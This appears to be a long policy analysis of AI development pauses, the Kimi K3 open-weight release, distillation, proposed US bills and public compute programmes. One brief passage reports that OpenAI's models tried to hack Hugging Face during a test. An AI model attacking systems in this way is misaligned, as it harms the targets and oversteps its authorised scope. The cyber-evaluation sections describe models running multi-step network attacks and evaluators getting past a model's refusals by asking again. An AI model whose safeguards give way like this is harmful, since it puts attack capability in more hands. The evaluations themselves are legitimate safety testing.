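### How much a pause would achieve

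Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomes the idea but wants a longer pause. He used the group's model to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
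| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The 60- to 90-day estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If the rule covered only large improvements, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing its progress in many small updates.

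The effect of a pause depends as much on what is paused as on its length. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei called this delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's research continued during the delay. Lifland modelled the effect and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Delaying a model's use in research would slow the process that might make a lead grow by itself.

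Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, 14-day pauses would delay that by a total of 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer pause without waiting for its competitors. That would reduce any lead the company has, but a rival that did not pause could overtake it and build its own lead. A rule for every developer would keep leads temporary more reliably than one company's restraint.

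Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's wider plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the large companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but companies making small specialised models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to the plan's compulsory audits and risk assessments, but a weaker one to a waiting period that covers only the most capable models, since small companies would rarely build them.

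Foreign developers are a harder problem. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the invented example above, the waiting period has set the leader back more than five months by its fifth model, so an American law could use up most of that lead unless China adopted something similar. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

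On the same day, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The leading developer would reach a threshold first and have to stop, which would give others time to catch up. But if it also proved its safeguards first, it would move on first, and rivals with fewer safety researchers might stay behind for longer.

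Enforcing any of these rules would require detailed knowledge of a company's internal work. Developers use AI for almost everything, and might use the same model to write code for safety tests and for new training methods. An embedded evaluator could examine records of the model's work, but would often have to judge what the work was for. A company could also use the new model to generate ideas during the waiting period and begin testing them as soon as it ended.

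Even if a developer complied fully with the pause, it would keep any advantage in chips, and its rivals would receive no weights, methods or data. The pause also restricts only research on AI capabilities. During those 60 to 90 days, the developer could still use a model that nobody else had for lobbying, investing or hacking, so the pause does not remove the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

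A legislature could address that problem by requiring the developer to give several independent bodies hosted access as soon as the waiting period began. These could include a technical office of Congress, an allied government's testing institute and the maintainers of critical software. The developer's staff would still see the model first, but they would not be its only users during the wait, and defenders would have two or three months to prepare. That preparation would be worth much less if another developer had already released the weights of a comparable model.

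## Kimi K3 and the spread of open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and 11 days later it published the weights for anyone to download, though no court or legislature had required it to. If rivals can rely on releases like this, leads in AI may already shrink without a legal mandate, and imposing one would add little. But nobody can take the weights back once they are published, and several American proposals would make such releases rarer.

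### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can read a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models available from Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored K3 at 57 on its index of general ability. That put K3 third overall, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the index.

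In *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), Moonshot AI announced that it was releasing, along with the weights, a technical report on its training methods and some of the software it had used to train the model. No court has made an AI developer share that much. The company says an early version of K3 did most of the work of speeding up the low-level code that runs on its AI chips, so anyone who downloads K3 gets a tool that can help with some AI research.

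People can use K3 free for internal research or inside their own products, but other uses depend on the licence. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, calls it a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard text that permits almost anything, while TechInformed calls it a custom licence. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot's terms for an earlier model, Kimi K2, only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

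K3 was not especially cheap to use. According to Taboga's figures, its price per token was lower than that of its closest rivals, but it wrote about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. The total cost of running the tests is therefore a better guide to how expensive a model is to use than its price per token.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running all the tests | Tokens written per second |
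|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, from the Chinese company Zhipu) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Users can avoid Moonshot's prices by running K3 themselves, but few have the hardware. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need at least 12 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch.

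### What investors reacted to

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the market's response to K3 with its response to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025. For each release, he chose a window of a few days in which commentators said the market had reacted. He calculated how much prices changed from the first day's close to the last day's.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
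|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies took the largest losses. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million to train the model underlying R1, and it charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips, so NVIDIA lost the most. K3 brought no comparable saving. In Taboga's reading, investors learned that there was one more supplier at roughly the existing price, which hurt companies that sold similar models and little else.

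Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have cloud services, popular apps and long-standing customer relationships. Taboga calls these complementary assets. Other examples are the software that lets a model use tools, the search index that keeps its answers current, the chips that serve it, and the contracts that make someone liable when it fails. Publishing a model's weights transfers none of these assets, and he concludes that investors and policymakers should pay more attention to who owns them than to which model leads a ranking.

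The share prices are weak evidence for this conclusion. Taboga did not adjust them for other news, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to company earnings, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so we cannot tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. A large conglomerate's shares would also fall less than a specialist's even if its complementary assets did not protect its AI business, because that business is a small part of its value.

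His usage data are more informative. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American developers rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, but their share fell from 64 to 23 per cent. Open models accounted for most of the growth. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so open models have probably gained less in the market as a whole.

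If Taboga is right, a law that forced a developer to publish its weights would often leave its profits intact, much as Bell kept control of its own market after its patents became free to use. But Taboga studied profits, while a lead that grows through AI-automated research depends on how fast a developer improves its models. A company with modest sales could still pull ahead if it had the best internal model and enough compute to use it.

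### How far behind open models are

The latest systematic measurement of open models' lag behind closed ones covers only cyber skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the release of K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute gave open and closed models the same tests. For each open model, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

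GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, which require much longer planning, it only kept up with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The institute therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

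K3 came too late for that study. On 23 July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on the 32-step network attack that Mythos was the first model to finish. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so on this test K3 was roughly level with a closed model five months older.

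The evaluators also asked the models to exploit 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

Another open model soon did much better. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier. The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is well within the range that UK AISI had already measured. This time, though, open models had reached a skill that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, so Glasswing's members had a head start of about five months.

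All these figures compare open models with publicly known closed models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before announcing it, a measured lag of five months is really eight. With capability doubling every three months, the leader would then be 6.3 times ahead instead of 3.2. If a developer stopped releasing its best models, open models would catch up with its last public one, and the lag would seem to disappear while the developer's actual lead grew. Taboga noted speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve but found no public evidence of it. Mills's later reporting showed that Anthropic and OpenAI did have stronger internal models, but not that they were saving them to answer competitors.

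The ordinary spread of AI capabilities has therefore kept leads among publicly released models down to months. That is a good reason not to mandate the release of models that open developers will soon match anyway, but it is much less reassuring about models that companies keep internal.

### Distillation and the campaign against it

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The dispute is over developers distilling a competitor's model without permission.

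In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Taboga's summary, Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, tool use and coding, which were later among K3's strengths. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and no court has ruled on the claims.

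The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Moonshot credits its own engineering, and says design changes let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as K2 did. Both may have contributed, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each did.

There are technical reasons to doubt that distillation alone can close the gap. A model trained on another's successful answers sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If it has a small, independent chance ε of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in T steps is

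1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. A model that has practised the task itself, through reinforcement learning, is more likely to recover from an error than one trained only on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Distillation could therefore explain why K3 failed to complete exploits, which take many steps, and The Decoder also suggests it as a possible explanation. Developers can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most valuable material for training a copy.

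Anthropic made copying Claude harder in October by introducing safeguards that stop users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories over distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By mid-October, the administration had not added any Chinese laboratory to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, because of distillation, although Zhipu was already on the list.

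A successful crackdown on distillation would widen the leader's advantage, which is the opposite of what forced diffusion would do. Suppose open models trail by five months with distillation and would trail by twelve without it. If capability doubles every six months, the leader would go from being 1.8 times as capable as open models to 4 times. That wider gap might be worth accepting to slow a hostile government's AI programme, but if the same measures applied to everyone, they would also hold back smaller American and European developers.

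### Why later evidence comes too late

UK AISI points out that once people have copied a model's weights, the developer permanently loses options that a host keeps, such as adding filters or withdrawing the model. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars.

Evaluators have often not needed to remove open-weight models' safeguards. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got round this by asking again.

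The argument holds even if no one can show that a model is dangerous on the day of its release, because people may later find new ways to get more out of it, connect it to better tools or train it further. Suppose a model causes harm at a steady rate and the evidence takes six months to emerge. A provider that had kept the weights private could stop the harm then, but released weights might go on causing it for three years, until defenders had repaired everything the model could exploit. The total harm would be six times as great. A developer that delays release can still publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public.

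There was little time to learn about K3 before Moonshot released its weights. The joint assessment came out four days earlier, and the evaluators called it preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. Even if the result had been alarming, the American and British governments would have had no legal means to stop Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, from publishing the weights.

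In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committee cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals will use open models for serious attacks, but it doesn't show that they would have failed without one.

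### Defence, scrutiny and added risk

Defenders use open models too. In July, OpenAI's models tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the episode counts against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since the attack involved no open-weight models. A defender with its own copy of a model does not depend on a provider that might refuse a security request or restrict who can use its best model.

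UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At the lowest price, a small hospital could afford to test its own network far more often, but a criminal could also attack far more networks.

Whether defenders benefit more than attackers probably depends on the field. Defenders can distribute a software fix within days. But Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Evidence from cybersecurity therefore does little to show whether a model skilled in biology is safe to release.

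Open weights also allow research that hosted access does not. Outsiders can examine a model's internal calculations and repeat each other's experiments without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw the model. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. But most of this benefit comes from having some good open models and does not require every frontier model to be open.

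Supporters of open release also argue that a new model should be judged only by the risk it adds to that of existing models. Four publicly available closed models had completed the 32-step attack before K3 did. Evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards for testing, however, so the fairer comparison is with GLM-5.2, which completed six fewer steps on average than K3. If another developer would have released an equally capable open model five months later, K3's release added at most five months of risk. But every developer can make this argument. If they all release early because somebody else soon will, dangerous capabilities spread sooner, even though each release seems to add little risk.

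### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate over K3 quickly turned to American law. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including Sacks, replied that stricter scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, because competitors would find it harder to release models.

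Two days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in which 25 signatories opposed restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and free customers from dependence on one provider. The signatories accept that nobody can reliably trace or reverse the changes people make to released weights. But they say that closed models also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want laws against unlawful extraction that do not restrict distillation itself. They ask for public support and oppose "premature restrictions", but they do not ask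 that anyone be required to release models.

Many of them have a commercial interest in this position. Free models increase demand for NVIDIA's chips and Microsoft's cloud services, which are the complementary assets that Taboga expects to keep their value.

In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access would always favour defenders, and thought it could just as easily favour attackers.

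His critics find this inconsistent. The Next Web notes that when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other models already had the same capability. The letter's signatories make a similar point about open weights. Mishcon de Reya finds it odd that an industry accused of training on pirated books should complain when others train on its models' answers. The firm adds that keeping capable AI from the wrong governments is "not a safety argument", though it may be a sensible policy.

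These objections don't show that Amodei is wrong about the risk. What the tests would measure matters more for his proposal. If developers could pass by adding effective safeguards, a closed model with good filters might pass while an equally capable open one failed, because users could remove the open model's safeguards. The same test for every model could then effectively ban the most capable open ones. Amodei mentions research on making open weights safer, which might eventually reduce this difference. He also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's cooperation.

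An article in Tech Policy Press argues more openly for restriction, holding that safety reviews mean little unless governments ban the models that fail. It compares the usual objection, that a ban would bind only law-abiding users because copies spread worldwide within minutes, to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent. But a government can seize a gun, whereas it has no practical way to find every copy of a file. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

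### Proposals to schedule or block releases

American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition lawsuits for working together against theft, distillation and other threats. In Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

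The proposal resembles an exclusivity term that a developer chooses to accept. Because it offers something in return, it would be easier to defend in court than an uncompensated duty. Competing hosts could run the released models, which should push prices towards the cost of computing. But the laboratories would use their new freedom to suppress distillation, so rivals would gain the released models but lose some of the technology they could get through distillation. If the released models were much weaker than those rivals could otherwise have distilled, the bargain could slow diffusion overall. A leader that expected to pull far ahead could also refuse the bargain and forgo the protection.

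Most bills in Congress would increase control over releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three later proposals, none of which has become law.

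| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

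A power to block releases would probably affect open weights most, because officials can order changes to a risky model that a company hosts but cannot reverse a decision to publish its weights. Officials who expect blame for any disaster would have good reason to refuse publication. There would then be fewer or weaker American open models, and more developers might turn to Chinese ones. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* warns that fear of open models is already causing the US to lose ground to China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

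The SAFE AI Act, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026), could also restrain a leading AI company directly. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require continued human oversight of its research. Rivals might then stay closer to the leader even if they had access to fewer model weights. But most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than three times the five-month lag between Mythos and the open model that matched its ability to build exploits.

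American law cannot guarantee that Chinese developers will keep publishing, either. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relying on state funds, shareholders and subsidised compute. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. If it does, rivals outside China will lose the main source of open models near the frontier. An American release mandate could replace that source only if American developers had equally good models that regulators considered safe to publish.

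## Public and shared computing power

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can afford enough chips to serve it to a large number of customers. A rival that licensed a leader's weights would have the same problem. If it also received the leader's training methods, it would need compute to test them on its own data, and far more to train a successor. Without that compute, it could only keep running models that the leader had already replaced.

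A government can buy compute for others to share, or make cloud companies provide it. Several governments have chosen to buy it, so far on a small scale.

### Public programmes in late 2026

The table counts chips in units of the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, or close equivalents.

| Programme | AI chips | Funding | Who may apply | How users get time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | 1,360, plus older types | $35 million over five years for operations; $100 million for regional hubs | US researchers and teachers; small companies with federal grants | Monthly peer review; up to 12 months' use |
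| AI factories, European Union | 25,000 at the largest of 19 | €2.6 billion | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Calls for applications |
| AI gigafactories, European Union (planned) | At least 600,000 across seven sites | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | Users from approved countries | Public bodies allot the time they buy; operators sell the rest |
| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | About 5,400, plus about 1,000 Intel chips | £225 million for the largest machine | UK researchers and small companies | Calls for applications |
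| CalCompute, California (planned) | Undecided | Depends on the state budget | Undecided | Undecided |

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on computers that federal agencies and companies provide. The American total is the sum of the machines that *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed in January 2026. This total overstates NAIRR's capacity because another federal programme also allots time on some of the machines.

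The $35 million described in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) pays for a portal, coordination and user support. The National Science Foundation's $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). In 2023, the task force that designed NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years.

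Companies donate some of the rest. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, Voltage Park promises a million hours of H100 time, enough to run 114 chips for a year. But donors can stop giving. In January, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

NAIRR has served about 900 teams, but its rules make it a poor base for a commercial challenger. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program* page, start-ups and small businesses are eligible only if they have federal grants. Users must also make their research products openly available, so a company would have to release work it hoped to sell.

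The EU's planned gigafactories are much larger. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* describes four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000. Industry would build and run them. According to a question-and-answer page from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, the EU and its member states would get a percentage of each site's computing time over five years in return for their money, and each member state would decide who used its share.

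According to EuroHPC JU's slides for bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), public money can cover at most a third of the cost of the computing equipment. If the public's share of computing time matched its share of the cost, it would control about 200,000 of the 600,000 chips. Operators could sell the rest to other customers, including what the slides call "international hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies. Some of Europe's new capacity could therefore serve the American companies it is supposed to help Europe compete with.

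Most of the public money is also uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2035, which member states have not agreed on.

The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped. EuroHPC JU planned to open the bidding in February 2026 or later and opened it on 30 July. It has since moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites from November to February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026), because some member states needed more time to approve their budgets. Winners will have up to 18 months to start operating, so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would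 grow 16-fold in the two years after the bidding opened.

Most of the British capacity is in one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030, to more than 100,000 chips. CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still mostly a plan. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires a group of experts to design the cluster and recommend who should use it. Their report is due by January 2027, but even this work depends on the legislature funding it.

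### The gap with a leading laboratory

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of that year. This was a forecast, and he did not say which chips, but a million H100s is probably a low estimate of OpenAI's compute in late 2026. That is 40 times the capacity of Europe's largest AI factory, about 180 times that of the British H100-class chips and about 735 times that of NAIRR's. Even if all 19 AI factories were as large as the biggest, their combined capacity would be less than half that of a million H100s.

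OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers, but public programmes also divide theirs among hundreds of projects. If a leading developer trained a model on 250,000 chips in three months, Europe's largest AI factory would need 30 months to do the same, even if it served no other users. With capability doubling every six months, the frontier would be 32 times as capable when the factory finished as when it started.

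Together, the gigafactories would have 60 per cent as many chips as OpenAI expected to have in 2025. But the chips would be spread across seven sites, and a frontier training run works best with its chips close together. No site would need more than 100,000 chips, a tenth of OpenAI's expected total.

These programmes can still be useful. A university can test a safety method or examine an open-weight model with a few hundred chips. But it usually cannot reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a frontier system, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

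### Duties on cloud companies

A legislature could get compute to rivals much faster by requiring cloud companies to share what they already have. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed one such duty, a ban on cloud companies discriminating between customers. It is part of their plan to apply rules from regulated industries such as railways and telephones to AI's supply chain. The ban resembles the equal-access rule for models but covers the chips that developers rent.

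Neither the United States nor the EU appears to impose such a duty by law. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but it doesn't require any provider to accept them or reserve chips for them.

A ban on discrimination would help most where a cloud company has a stake in a developer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each has a reason to favour one customer over its rivals. But the ban would not help a developer that could not afford the price. A leader with higher revenue can outbid its rivals and reserve chips years ahead on terms that are formally open to everyone.

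A duty to reserve capacity would address that problem directly, though it remains hypothetical. Suppose a cloud company with 500,000 AI chips had to set aside a tenth of them for developers behind the frontier. Those 50,000 chips would provide twice the capacity of Europe's largest AI factory, and the developers could use them as soon as existing contracts allowed.

A reservation creates no new chips, so other customers would have to give up theirs. A cloud company that expected to sell a tenth of each new data centre cheaply would also build fewer of them. Charging the market price would protect investment, but many of the intended users could not pay it. The rule would not cover a leader that owned its data centres unless the legislature extended it to them. If it did, the rule would slow the leader's research as well as speed up its rivals', so it could narrow a lead more than a public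 pool of the same size.

### The American rule on remote access

The strongest recent evidence of how much compute matters is a US rule that restricts access to it. American export controls had limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of that gap. Its export-control bureau said the aim was to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

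According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. What counts is where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so the rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

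The rule sets a low threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold, little more than half of NAIRR's 1,360. The threshold applies to all covered companies using a data centre combined, and several linked data centres can count as one.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. If the forecast is right, Moonshot's skilled researchers, its own training methods and the weights of K3 would not be enough for it to keep up.

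A longer gap between releases leaves Moonshot further behind by the time it replaces a model, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as K3 was. If each model starts five months behind, Moonshot is 11 months behind just before the next release when releases are six months apart, and 17 months behind when they are 12 months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 3.6 times as capable at that point in the first case and 7.1 times as capable in the second.

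This is a forecast from anonymous sources, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences or data centres below the threshold. Tighter controls on distillation could also slow Moonshot down, making it hard to isolate the effect of the chip rule. Still, the forecast fits the view that experiments, as well as ideas, limit the pace of research.

The same rule formally removed an export control on the weights of some AI models. That control was part of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. American policy therefore now restricts foreign access to compute more tightly than access to weights. Compute is easier to restrict, since the government can end Moonshot's access to rented American chips within months.

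### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, wants a much more ambitious public resource. In July 2026 he argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies increasingly decide who can do frontier research. His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

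He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But he thinks secrecy makes these dangers harder to manage, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. If the best researchers can work on frontier AI only by joining a secretive company, fewer of them can do this from outside.

His alternative is a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, support staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open even though telephone and computer companies had reasons to close them.

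The comparison is weakest on computing power, because any number of networks can adopt the same open protocol, but two researchers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. Konwinski gives no budget for the commons and no rule for dividing its chips. He also relies on companies to contribute, and a company with a growing lead would have little reason to offer its best model.

He concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but expects scarcity to push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those laboratories overlook. That is plausible, since researchers with few chips have a strong incentive to use them efficiently. But if they published a better training method, the leader could apply it to far more chips. Researchers using the commons would also find it hard to discover improvements that work only in very large training runs. The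 commons would therefore do more for independent scrutiny than for contestability, unless governments paid for something close to a frontier laboratory.

### What governments would gain and risk

The EU's planned spending of €30 billion on 600,000 chips works out at €50,000 per chip, including buildings and other equipment. At that price, a million chips would cost €50 billion. EuroHPC JU treats five years as a typical life for this kind of equipment, so maintaining the capacity would cost roughly €10 billion a year, before electricity and researchers. Governments could afford this, but only by giving it priority over other large projects.

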